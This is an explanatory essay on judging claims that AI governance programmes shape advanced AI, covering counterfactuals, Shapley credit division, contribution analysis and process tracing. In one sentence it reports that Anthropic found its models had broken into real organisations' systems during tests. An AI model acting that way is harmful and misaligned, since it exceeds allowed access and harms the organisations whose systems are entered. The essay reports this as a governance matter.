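# Evidence for claims that governance programmes will shape advanced AI

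## What it means to say that a programme shapes AI

AI governance consists of the rules, institutions and organised pressure through which governments and other groups try to affect how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which only a few companies develop. People who run governance efforts often say that they shape, steer or redirect the technology. Some of them may be right, but these words can mean anything from holding a conference to changing what the largest developers build, so anyone checking such a claim first has to work out what it means.

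Governance programmes differ mainly in the force behind them. A law, such as the European Union's AI Act, binds the companies that operate where it applies. A treaty binds the states that join it. An export rule limits what sellers may ship abroad, such as the specialised chips that developers use to train their models. A voluntary pledge rests only on the signatory's word and reputation. Testing institutes examine models for dangerous abilities and tell governments and developers what they find. Grants pay for research or advocacy, and campaigns press people with power to use it differently.

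Programme evaluators distinguish outputs from outcomes. An output is something a programme produces, such as a report, a meeting or a signed pledge, while an outcome is a change in what other people or organisations do. Staff can guarantee an output by working hard, but they can't guarantee an outcome because it depends on somebody else. Charities often fail to separate the two. The headline figures in the European AI & Society Fund's *Our impact in 2024* are €3.5 million in new grants, support for 45 organisations and 14 fellows, and more than €5 million in new funding. The grants are outputs. The new funding is a mixed case. The Fund pools money from foundations for civil society groups in Europe, but it also aims to persuade more foundations to pay for such work, and a foundation that starts paying has changed what it does.

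A theory of change is an account of the steps by which a programme's organisers expect its activity to achieve its aim. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) advises evaluators to set out the possible outputs, outcomes and wider impacts, the mechanisms that connect them, the assumptions involved, and any existing evidence for those assumptions. The guidance was written for AI tools used in public services, such as a chatbot on a government website, and not for attempts to govern AI companies. However, it says that the principles of good impact evaluation are the same for any government programme.

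### Four meanings of "trajectory"

The trajectory of AI is the course of its development, and people use the word for at least four things. One is pace, or how quickly systems gain new abilities. Another is technical direction, or which kinds of system developers build and by what methods. A third is safety, or how likely the systems are to cause serious harm through misuse or malfunction. A fourth is control, or who owns the systems, who decides what they are for and who profits.

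Evidence about one of these is not evidence about another. Suppose an export rule keeps advanced chips out of a country and its developers fall a year behind. That is evidence about pace in one country and about control, since it affects who leads, but it doesn't show that anybody's systems have become safer. The developers who lack chips may also turn to methods that need fewer of them, which would change the technical direction in a way nobody planned. Or suppose a government makes expensive safety tests compulsory. Systems might become safer while small firms leave the market and control passes to a few large ones. A supporter and a critic of that law could both truthfully say that it had shaped the trajectory of AI.

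The European AI & Society Fund is mostly concerned with who controls AI. Its *Strategy 2026-2030* argues that a handful of technology companies have captured the direction of AI, and promises to help the fund's networks "counter the powerful interests that dominate AI's trajectory". An institute that tests models for dangerous abilities is usually concerned with safety. Both can say that they shape AI, though the evidence for their claims may barely overlap.

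### Forecasts, reports and aims

If an institute has made AI safer, somebody should in principle be able to find traces of its influence, such as a letter, the minutes of a meeting or a product that changed. The claim that an institute will make AI safer is a forecast. It has no such traces yet, so its support has to come from the theory of change and the record of similar programmes.

The research group IAPS gives a fairly clear report of past influence in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, which introduces a paper on the international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. The introduction attributes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary company pledges, to the summits' format, regular schedule and ability to win promises from governments and industry. This explanation may or may not be correct, but it names a result and a cause.

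Stating an aim is different from forecasting or reporting a result. A charity can say that it works to end hunger without claiming any success so far. In much writing about AI governance, it is unclear whether a statement is an aim, a forecast or a report. This is because present participles such as "shaping" and "ensuring" are common, and they can describe a hope, work in progress or a finished achievement.

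### Six links in a strong claim

Someone who says that a programme changed the trajectory of AI is really making six claims at once:

1. Production: the programme produced something.
2. Receipt: people with the power to decide received it.
3. Use: they used it when they deliberated.
4. Decision: a decision changed as a result.
5. Conduct: AI developers changed what they do.
6. Trajectory: the course of AI development changed, in at least one of its four senses.

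The decision-makers may be in a ministry, a court or the AI company itself. If the programme is a law, passing it counts as production, and the later steps depend on the regulators and companies that have to apply it. The claims about decision, conduct and trajectory are much harder to establish than the others because they imply a comparison with what would have happened without the programme.

An invented example shows how each link leads to the next and where it can fail. A government founds the Larkfield Institute to test AI models before companies release them. Its staff test a new model from a company called Norvane and find that, in 12 of 50 trials, the model guided an untrained person through a break-in to a mock hospital network. They write a report, which is production. They send it to Norvane nine days before the launch, and the executive who approves releases reads it, which is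 receipt. Receipt would have failed if the report had gone to a public affairs office that filed it. Norvane's release committee then spends an hour on the finding and asks its engineers to reproduce it, which is use. If the committee had only thanked Larkfield in the launch announcement, it would have received the report without using it.

The committee postpones the launch by three weeks and orders a repair. Larkfield has changed a decision, unless Norvane's own testers had already found the flaw and asked for the same delay. The engineers retrain the model, the break-in now works in 1 trial of 50, and Norvane adopts the hospital test for all its later models, so conduct has changed too. Conduct would hardly have changed if the engineers had only blocked the exact requests Larkfield's staff tried.

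It remains unclear whether the institute changed the trajectory of AI. A rival may release an equally capable model with the same flaw a month later, and people who want to break into hospitals will use that one. For AI systems in general to become safer, other developers would have to make similar repairs, or governments would have to make the test a condition of release. A three-week delay to one product is little evidence of a change in the field's pace, and the story contains no evidence about who controls AI. Larkfield's director could still say truthfully that the institute made one company's models harder to misuse, which would be a real achievement but a much smaller one than making advanced AI safe.

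The length of the chain matters most for forecasts. If Larkfield's founders gave each of the six links an 80% chance of holding, assuming that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would have about a 26% chance of holding (0.8⁶). This figure can understate the programme's overall chance of success, because the programme may have other routes to its aim, and these can only add to the 26%. For example, an institute whose reports every company ignores might still train the people who later write a good law.

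### Two published statements

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, offers a simple check for inflated claims in the neighbouring field of AI evaluation. The check consists of three questions: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? The main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that developers use to test models. According to the brief, a high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim about specialised scientific fields in general needs more evidence, and the score gives very little support to a claim about general graduate-level reasoning.

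The questions were written for claims about AI systems, chiefly about what the systems can do, not about institutes or funds. They apply fairly well to governance programmes, with one gap. A model's test answers come from the model itself, whereas many people and organisations contribute to a law or a summit. Evidence about a programme can therefore match the claimed result and still leave open who caused it.

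#### The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative

This initiative is a research programme at the University of Oxford that combines policy analysis with expertise in machine learning. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026), it is helping to shape how governments and institutions respond to AI, "ensuring that the development of advanced AI systems delivers public benefit". Helping to shape responses is a modest claim about decisions, but the quoted words make a much stronger claim about the trajectory of AI, because "ensuring" implies a guarantee.

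In support, the School lists research that informs policy discussions at the UN and in the EU, Britain and the United States; affiliates in senior roles at the EU AI Office, at the UK AI Safety Institute and in work on standards and codes; the initiative's mix of governance and technical skill; and an official event before the 2026 AI summit in India. Informing a discussion is at best evidence that the research is used, and the mix of skills only describes the staff. Affiliates in senior roles are well placed to use the initiative's work, but it matters whether a regulator hired people the initiative had trained or the initiative took on people who already had influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025), for instance, welcomes the scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report as a new affiliate.

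The Indian event is easier to examine. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) says that India's principal scientific adviser and a senior official from the technology ministry attended a closed-door dialogue in New Delhi, whose findings would "feed into" the summit's deliberations. Their attendance is good evidence of receipt. The event's official status adds less than it seems to, because the Government of India had invited almost any kind of organisation in the world to propose such events, and offered those it selected co-branding and visibility. Northeast Herald's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 attracts over 35,000 registrations* reports more than 1,300 proposals and over 500 events.

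The School says the dialogue helped to set the summit's agenda. Two of the dialogue's three panels dealt with inclusion and social good and with human capital, and the summit did take up such subjects. But the Indian government had already named all of them as summit themes in its call for proposals, so we would expect the same overlap if the organisers had fitted the dialogue to the summit. The third panel was on international governance and safety. In Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), participants say the summit moved away from safety as its organising idea and towards the spread and adoption of AI, though safety was still discussed.

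The initiative has better evidence than this, though the School only alludes to it. Marta Ziosi, who leads the initiative's work on best practices, helped to draft the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) lists her as a vice-chair of one of the working groups. According to the newsletter, most major providers have since signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A member of staff therefore helped to make a decision that matters to frontier developers, but her share in it is hard to judge. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024) records nearly 1,000 attendees at the opening session and almost 430 submissions to the consultation, and the Commission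 chose the chairs and vice-chairs as independent experts.

A company's signature on the Code does not show that the company changed its conduct. The initiative's own researchers compared the draft Code's safety measures with commitments that leading companies had already made, and where the two overlap, a company could sign without changing what it does. The evidence supports the claim that the initiative's work was used, and very probably that it contributed to a decision, but it falls far short of showing that advanced AI will benefit the public.

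There is also a little testimony from recipients of the initiative's advice. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, calls the advice of the initiative's co-director, Robert Trager, and his team "invaluable" to the agency's AI Governance Dialogue. A recipient's thanks are normally stronger evidence than a programme's account of itself, but they are weaker here because the initiative lists the same report as a joint publication.

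#### The European AI & Society Fund

The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* says the Fund supports 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries "to shift the direction of AI". Read strictly, this is a claim about the support the Fund provides and a statement of its aim. The Fund's *About Us* goes further and says that the Fund and its partners are "shaping AI to serve people, society and planet". Its theory of change is that grants build a stronger community of advocates, who then shape debate, set the policy agenda and hold companies to account. The longest step is the last one, from laws and court rulings to a change in who directs the technology.

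There is plenty of evidence that programmes produce work. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* reports €2.4 million in new funding for 2025, and 15 grants from a record 325 proposals for work on accountability. The Fund's *Impact report* goes well beyond this and claims influence on a decision. It credits grantees' collaboration with victories in the AI Act, saying that the European Parliament adopted civil society positions on biometric identification, emotion recognition and predictive policing, among other issues. This claim is specific enough to check, but it rests on what grantees told their own funder in April 2023, and the Parliament's position was not yet law because the member states' governments also had to agree.

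A Spanish court case is stronger evidence of influence. The director of Civio, a civic group, says that the Fund's money helped it take a case about a public algorithm called BOSCO to the Supreme Court, where it won a precedent on transparency. A litigant's part in a ruling is usually clear, because there is no case without a claimant. But the algorithm belonged to the Spanish state, so the ruling affects how open governments must be about the software they use and has very little bearing on who controls frontier AI.

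The European AI & Society Fund's boldest claims are the hardest to assess. *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* credits the Fund's grantees with securing new safety measures for children who use AI chatbots and with putting "a brake" on the growth of data centres. Either would be a change in conduct, and slower building of data centres could also affect the pace of AI, since developers need them to train and run their models. But the announcement doesn't name any company, measure or site, and an outsider would need those details to start checking the claims.

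## What would have happened without the programme

Saying that a programme changed something means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators have to estimate it from other evidence.

People often make the easier comparison between conditions before and after a programme, which can be misleading. Suppose serious AI incidents rise from 10 a month to 14 in the year after a government founds a testing institute. The institute has still helped if there would otherwise have been 20 a month. If incidents had instead fallen from 10 to 6, the institute would deserve no credit if companies were already fixing the flaws for their own reasons.

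### Effects over time

The counterfactual effect of a programme at time t is the outcome with the programme minus the outcome without it:

effect(t) = Y₁(t) − Y₀(t)

In each period, Y₁ is the outcome with the programme and Y₀ is the outcome without it. The total effect is the sum of Y₁ − Y₀ over the periods considered.

Suppose a campaign persuades a government to make AI companies report security flaws in their models. The rule takes effect in January 2027, lasts ten years and prevents five break-ins a month, or 600 in all. But the ministry was already preparing the same rule and would have introduced it in September 2027. The campaign therefore makes a difference only for the eight months from January to August, when the rule prevents 40 break-ins, one fifteenth of its total.

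Preventing forty break-ins may be well worth the cost of a campaign. The eight months may also be unusual. If a company released a model in March that was very good at hacking, and everybody had repaired their systems by August, the rule could bring most of its benefit in those months.

Usually nobody knows when the rule would have come without the programme. If there was a 75% chance that it would have come eight months later and a 25% chance that it wouldn't have come within the ten years, the expected effect is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 600, or 180 break-ins. The 25% chance accounts for 150 of these. A campaigner's claim that "this would never have happened without us" affects the total most, and it often has the least evidence behind it.

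The comparison also has to allow for what other people would have done. *the counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an essay on a discussion forum for effective altruists, warns against assuming that if one organisation disappeared, everyone else would behave as before. In one example, a charity spends $1 million on bednets, and Britain's aid department would otherwise have spent $500,000 on them. *Shapley values* (2019), an essay on how to divide credit, adds the assumption that the department spends the money it saved on something half as valuable. The charity's effect is then worth $750,000 of bednets, which is its own $1 million minus the $500,000 it displaced, plus $250,000 for the department's other spending.

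A programme can also attract money from other funders. If the charity's commitment leads a foundation to add $400,000, which it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable, the charity's effect is $1.2 million, not $1.4 million. The same correction applies to the new funding the European AI & Society Fund reports. Even if the Fund persuaded all of those donors, its effect is only the difference between what the money does now and what it would have done elsewhere.

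### Attribution and contribution

Attribution means finding that one programme caused an outcome, or a measured part of it, while contribution means finding that the programme was one of several causes. A member of the Oxford initiative's staff contributed to the EU's Code of Practice by helping to draft it. Attributing part of the Code to her would require showing which passages would have been different without her.

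It is easier to show that a programme contributed, but contribution is weak evidence of how much difference the programme made. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time. Each clearly contributed to mathematics, but if either had never lived, the other would still have produced calculus. *Shapley values* points out that neither made any difference on the counterfactual measure.

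A more recent case of shared influence came in May 2026, when the White House was about to issue an executive order on AI testing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited the heads of AI companies to the signing, then cancelled it after an overnight pressure campaign by technology figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Lennett calls the two versions nearly identical, which would mean the lobbyists gained little beyond a short delay. But CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that earlier drafts gave the government 90 days' access to new models before release, while the final order allows "up to" 30. If so, the lobbying probably had a real effect on the text.

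It is much harder to say who caused the effect. One phone call might have been enough, or Trump might have yielded only because several people he listens to objected at once. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't work out how much each lobbyist contributed.

### Three actors and one law

In an invented example, a senator (A) and two campaign groups (B and C) all worked for a law, and it passed. For each of them, the table gives the share of the law that would have been lost if that one alone had not taken part, followed by their share of the credit, calculated as the Shapley value.

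| What the law needed | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without C | Sum | Shapley value (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 300% | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Any one of them | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| A and either B or C | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

If all three were necessary for the law to pass, each can truthfully say that the law would have failed without their work. A funder who adds up the claims in their annual reports will count three laws instead of one. If any one of them would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so each seems to deserve no credit, although the law would not exist if none of them had acted. In the last row, the sum happens to be right, but the two campaigns get no credit even though the senator needed one of them.

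*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that the individual figures are right and that the mistake is adding them together. What would have happened without A is a different question from what would have happened without A, B and C together, and the answers to the separate questions need not sum to the answer to the joint one. This is correct, so a funder with grants to all three should ask what the whole group achieved, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to divide the credit.

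The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, does divide it. Imagine that the actors join the effort one at a time, and give each actor whatever its arrival adds. Do this for every possible order of arrival and take the average. For actor i among n actors:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)]

The function v gives the value that a group of actors would have produced by itself. In the last row of the table, v is 1 for any group that contains A and at least one of the two campaigns, B and C, and 0 for any other group. The three actors can arrive in six orders, and in each order the credit goes to the actor whose arrival makes the law possible. B gets the credit in the order A, B, C, and C gets it in the order A, C, B. In the other four orders, at least one campaign is already there when A arrives, so A gets the credit.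 A's share is therefore 4/6, and B and C get 1/6 each.

*Shapley values* gives the same figures for an organisation with one vacancy and two equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. With three applicants, the organisation's share rises to 75% and each applicant's falls to about 8%, because an actor whom others could easily replace gets a smaller share.

The main argument for the method is that no other division has all its properties. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists the axioms Shapley introduced. Roughly, the shares must add up to the whole, an actor who never makes a difference must get nothing, swapping the actors' names must not change what each role receives, and an actor's share of two combined projects must equal the sum of its shares in each. *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, which Cambridge University Press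 put online in 2012, applies this mathematics to legislatures, including the US Congress. It measures the power the rules give members before anyone votes. Measuring who brought about a particular law requires evidence about what people did and how others responded.

### What shares of credit cannot settle

The first two rows of the table have the same Shapley values but call for opposite funding decisions. If the law needs all three actors and B is about to run out of funds, a grant to B saves the law. If any one actor is enough, the same grant achieves nothing. B's share is one third in both cases, so a funder can't use it to decide whether the next grant is worth making.

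Supporters of the Shapley value reply that people who look only at their own counterfactual effect can also choose badly. In an example from *Shapley values*, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If both fund the joint project, each can claim all 15 units, which looks better than 10. But the total benefit is then 15 units, when separate projects would have produced 20. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so donors who go by it choose the separate projects.

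The example depends on both donors still being free to choose. Once Bob has irrevocably paid his half, Alice can add 15 units by completing the joint project and only 10 by funding her own. If she divides the credit equally, she compares 7.5 with 10 and wrongly funds her own project. A defender can repair the method by treating Bob's payment as fixed, but then Alice is the only actor left and her Shapley value equals her counterfactual effect. A funder deciding on a grant should therefore first ask which of the other funders' decisions are still open. If they all are, it should talk to the other funders and compare whole plans.

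The calculation also needs a value for every possible group, including groups that never existed. Three actors form eight groups, counting the empty one, and ten actors form 1,024. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session for the EU's Code of Practice. Evaluators can merge them into a few blocs, such as companies, civil society and officials, but merging them affects the answer.

*Shapley values* uses a vaccination drive to show that an actor's share of the credit depends on how the evaluator counts the other actors. A state government vaccinates three million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. If the evaluator counts the government as one actor, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. The share falls to about 45,000 if the evaluator counts the government as ten agencies, all of them necessary, although nobody has done anything differently. An institute's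 share of the credit for an AI law could shrink in the same way if an evaluator counted each ministry separately.

### Influence that lasts

If a programme aims to affect the long-run course of AI, it matters how long a change lasts as well as who caused it. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) offer a way to combine the two in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, which considers a feature of the world, such as a law or a habit, and an event that may have brought it about. Jakob (2022), in *Visualizations of the significance*, gives the definitions from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Significance is the average value the feature adds, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency concerns whether it would have come about anyway.

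In the formal definitions, V is the total value of the feature and T is its duration, both given that the event happens. ΔV and ΔT are the changes the event makes to them.

- Significance = ΔV / ΔT
- Persistence = T
- Contingency = ΔT / T

Multiplying persistence, contingency and significance gives ΔV, the value the event adds. For the rule on reporting security flaws, persistence is 120 months, contingency is 8/120 and significance is five break-ins a month, so ΔV is 40 break-ins, as before.

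Significance here is a feature's average value over only the time that the event adds. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a feature is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. Without the event it would exist in the second and third periods, and with the event it exists in all four. The event adds the periods worth 1 and 8, so significance is 4.5. Persistence is 4 and contingency is one half, so the product of the three is 9.

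One objection is that much of what governance programmes do doesn't change how long something lasts. Suppose an institute helps a regulator enforce an existing reporting rule, so that the rule prevents six break-ins a month instead of five. Over ten years, that prevents 120 more break-ins, but the rule starts and ends on the same dates. ΔT is therefore zero, so contingency is zero and calculating significance requires dividing by zero. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions make most sense when an event mainly adds time. They sketch an alternative in which significance is V/T and contingency is ΔV/V. This gives the correct total for the institute (6 × 120 × 1/6 = 120), but they note that contingency becomes harder to estimate because it has to cover every way in which the value could have been different.

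Multiplying rough averages in this framework can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a new law is equally likely to be popular or contested. If it is popular, it will last 20 years but would have passed without the campaign. If it is contested, it will last only two years but would not have passed otherwise. The campaign therefore adds either zero or two years, for an expected addition of one year. Multiplying the average persistence of 11 years by the average contingency of one half gives 5.5 years instead. MacAskill and colleagues warn that the expectation of a product is not usually the product of the expectations, and their definition for uncertain cases avoids the error by dividing the expected added time by the expected duration. The error is serious in politics because the broad support that makes a law last also makes it likely to pass without any particular campaign.

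### What outlived Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. According to Engadget's *Trump executive order rescinds Biden's AI framework*, the order sought new standards for AI safety and security, protocols for watermarking AI content, and protections for civil rights and consumers. It also included plans to soften AI's effect on workers and a federal jobs portal to attract AI specialists. President Trump revoked it on his inauguration day in January 2025, in a single order that cancelled 78 of Biden's orders. He gave no reasons for revoking any of them, so the revocation is little evidence of whether the AI order was working.

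The order lasted just under 15 months. Its cancellation was a foreseeable risk, since any president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature and an election was a year away when Biden signed this one. But we might also measure whether the order's effects lasted. A standard can stay in use after the order that called for it is cancelled, and a specialist who joined the government through the portal can stay in her job.

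At least one institution set up to carry out some of the work in Biden's order has survived. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute shortly after he signed the order, and the Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. How much the order contributed to this is less certain, because Britain was founding a similar institute at about the same time and the United States might have followed without any order.

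The idea that the government should examine frontier models before release has also returned. Under Trump's order of June 2026, as CyberScoop describes it, companies may give the government early access to their models, and agencies are to develop classified tests for advanced hacking abilities. There are reasons to doubt that this is a delayed success for Biden's order. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) presents it as a break with Trump's earlier policy, which we would not expect if Biden's policy had quietly continued. There is also a more recent explanation. Sacks said that the order was meant only for models with a marked advance in hacking ability and gave as an example Anthropic's Mythos, which didn't exist when Biden signed his order.

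The content is narrower too. The provisions that Lennett lists are mostly about cyber security, and none match the 2023 order's plans for civil rights, consumers or workers. They include a consulting role for NIST, the standards agency that houses the renamed institute, which is the most obvious place to look for a connection to the 2023 order. If the new tests reuse methods or staff from the earlier period, Biden's order contributed to them. However, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it, so outsiders can't check.

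A further executive order and an industry accord followed in September. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. On the present evidence, Biden's order probably left behind an institution and some expertise, but testing may have returned as a policy more because of what the newest models can do than because of the order.

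### Better or worse

A programme can have a large and lasting effect and still do harm. MacAskill and colleagues' definitions allow for this, since a feature can have negative value (one of their examples is a headache). An AI governance programme can do harm in ways that its own records would not show.

Suppose a government gives the invented company Norvane a large grant because Norvane tests its models more carefully than its rival does. Without the grant, both companies would have tested their next models for six months. With it, Norvane is on course to win, so the rival cuts its testing to two months to keep up, and Norvane then cuts its own to three. The government could truthfully say in its annual report that the programme helped the more careful company to win, even though it sped up the race and made both models less safe than they would have been without the grant.

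An early success can also prevent a better one. Suppose that the ministry had been preparing a stronger reporting rule for September 2027, but dropped it because the campaign had already won one in January. The campaign's rule prevents five break-ins a month, and the stronger rule would have prevented eight. The campaign therefore prevents 40 break-ins in the first eight months, but over the remaining 112 months there are 336 more than there would have been under the stronger rule. Overall, the campaign leads to 296 more break-ins. If it counted only what its own rule prevented, it would report 600 fewer.

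Blame is as hard to divide as credit. *Shapley values* describes a case in which ten people each copy and release GPT-2, an early language model, and the first release does all the damage. Each can say that the other nine would have done it anyway, so on the counterfactual measure nobody did any harm, while the Shapley value gives each a tenth of the blame. A developer who says that a rival would have built the same dangerous system is making the same argument. The claim may be true, but it needs as much evidence as an institute's claim that a law would have failed without it.

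Evidence that a programme had influence does not show that the influence was beneficial, and the benefit is often more uncertain. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that a campaign caused a law, but thinks there is a 55% chance that the law is worth 100 units and a 45% chance that it is worth minus 100. The campaign's expected value is 0.9 × (55 − 45), or 9 units. Proving that the campaign caused the law would raise this only to 10, while learning that the law was 75% likely to be good would raise it to 45.

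The lobbying over Trump's order is a real example of this. According to CyberScoop, Sacks called the changes to the order, including the cut from 90 days to 30, "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. Someone who thinks the government needs three months to find dangerous flaws would see the same cut as a loss of safety. Even with better proof that the lobbyists caused the cut, we would not know which view is right.

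## How to test whether a programme caused a decision

A medical trial can show that a drug works because the researchers choose at random which patients receive it. With enough patients, chance differences between the two groups mostly cancel out, and the untreated patients show what would have happened to the others without the drug. Researchers can test some governance work the same way. A foundation that wants to know whether briefings on AI affect local politicians could pick 200 of 400 town councils at random, brief them, and compare their votes with those of the other 200.

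Claims about frontier AI usually concern one decision, such as a president's order, the passage of a law, or a company's choice to stop training a model. A trial can't show whether that decision would have been made without the lobbying, because there is no comparable case without it. A trial can still test an early step, such as whether members of a parliament read the briefings they receive.

Researchers who can't randomise often use a similar case that the programme didn't reach as a comparison. But the few companies that develop frontier AI react to each other. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed a security incident in July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found that its models had also broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic therefore couldn't have served as an unaffected comparison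 for OpenAI that August, because both companies were responding to the same event.

Similar campaigns can also end differently for reasons that have little to do with the campaigners. Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former policy director for a US senator, give two American examples in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Supporters of health care reform and of a climate bill both spent many years and a lot of money on research, coalitions and publicity. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck, in which case the two results are weak evidence about whose tactics were better.

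The programme itself may also change. Tsui, Hearn and Young (2014), in *Monitoring and evaluation of policy influence and advocacy*, a guide commissioned by the Gates Foundation, point out that advocates often change their aims at short notice and can't always plan their work in advance. So evaluators tend to study the single case closely and ask which explanation best fits the evidence it left.

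### Contribution analysis

The Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis for programmes that nobody can test by experiment. The evaluator writes down how the programme is supposed to have worked, then checks that account against the evidence and against other explanations. Kane, Levine and colleagues describe six steps in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work* and add a seventh for using the results. The invented campaign for a rule on reporting security flaws illustrates these steps. The rule took effect in January 2027, the campaign's director says the campaign won it, and an evaluator wants to know whether that is true.

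1. Set the question. The evaluator asks whether the campaign contributed to the ministry's decision to bring in the rule in January. Whether the rule made AI safer is a separate question.
2. Write down the theory of change, its weak points and the rival explanations. The campaign says it sent officials a draft rule, the officials used it, and the minister could therefore act early. The officials may never have opened the draft. The ministry may have been planning the rule already, or a serious break-in may have frightened the minister.
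3. Gather the evidence that already exists, such as emails, consultation papers and press reports, and put it in order of date.
4. Assemble the claim and look for holes. The emails show that officials received the draft in September 2026, but there is nothing yet to explain why they chose January.
5. Look for more evidence where the account is weakest. The evaluator interviews two former officials and asks the ministry for its internal timetable.
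6. Revise the claim. The timetable from August gives September 2027 as the starting date. A note from October says that the ministry can start in January because the campaign's draft has saved it the work. The claim that there would have been no rule without the campaign is now dead, and the claim that the campaign brought the rule forward by eight months is much stronger.
7. Use the result. The campaign learns that drafting text for officials worked, and it can check whether its petition did anything.

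The rival explanations in step 2 matter because almost any success story fits some of the evidence. An evaluator who never wrote down the ministry's own plans as a rival explanation might not have asked for the timetable. Tsui and colleagues recommend thinking through the theory of change at the start of a programme, so that its staff know what data to collect.

Contribution analysis has no rule for how much each piece of evidence should count, so one evaluator might treat the October note as close to proof, while another might think that a polite official was flattering the campaign. Process tracing is more explicit about how to weigh evidence.

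### Process tracing and its four tests

In process tracing, a researcher follows the steps between a supposed cause and its result and asks what evidence each step should have left. For each piece of evidence, the researcher asks how likely we would be to find it if the claim were true, and how likely if the claim were false. Political scientists use the answers to sort evidence into four tests, which Tsui and colleagues include in their guide with a description by David Collier.

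A straw in the wind is evidence that is only slightly more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the minister met the campaign's director in October. The meeting fits the claim, but ministers meet many people whose advice they ignore, and the campaign could have succeeded without a meeting.

A hoop test is one that a true claim has to pass. If the campaign brought the date forward, officials must have had its draft before they changed the date, so a draft that arrived in November can't have caused a decision in October. Passing proves little, since the ministry may have received drafts from six other groups.

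A smoking gun, such as the October note, is evidence that we would hardly ever find if the claim were false. Failing to find one weakens the claim only a little, because officials often settle things by telephone and leave no such note even when the claim is true.

Passing a doubly decisive test confirms a claim, as with a smoking-gun test, and failing it rules the claim out, as with a hoop test. Political records are seldom good enough for such a test, but suppose the ministry had to log every change to its timetable with the reason for it, and an auditor checked the log. The log should then show whether the campaign or something else caused the change.

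### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule turns the same idea into arithmetic. It works with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% probability is odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express the evaluator's belief before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds express it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

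Suppose the evaluator starts with a 20% probability that the campaign brought the rule forward, perhaps because about one in five similar campaigns has had a similar effect. She estimates a 30% chance of finding a note like the October one if the claim is true, and a 3% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.03, or 10. Finding the note raises the odds from 0.25 to 2.5, which is a probability of 71%. If she searches the file and finds no note, the ratio is 0.70/0.97, or about 0.72, and her probability falls to 15%.

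The table does this for all four tests, always from a prior of 20%. The probabilities are the author's illustration.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if the evidence turns up | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.50 | 23% | 17% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 32% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.03 | 71% | 15% |
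| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.03 | 89% | 1% |

Failing a hoop test should strictly rule out the claim that the programme caused the decision, but here it leaves a 2% chance because the records may be wrong. For example, the draft might have reached an official's private address in September and entered the ministry's system only in November.

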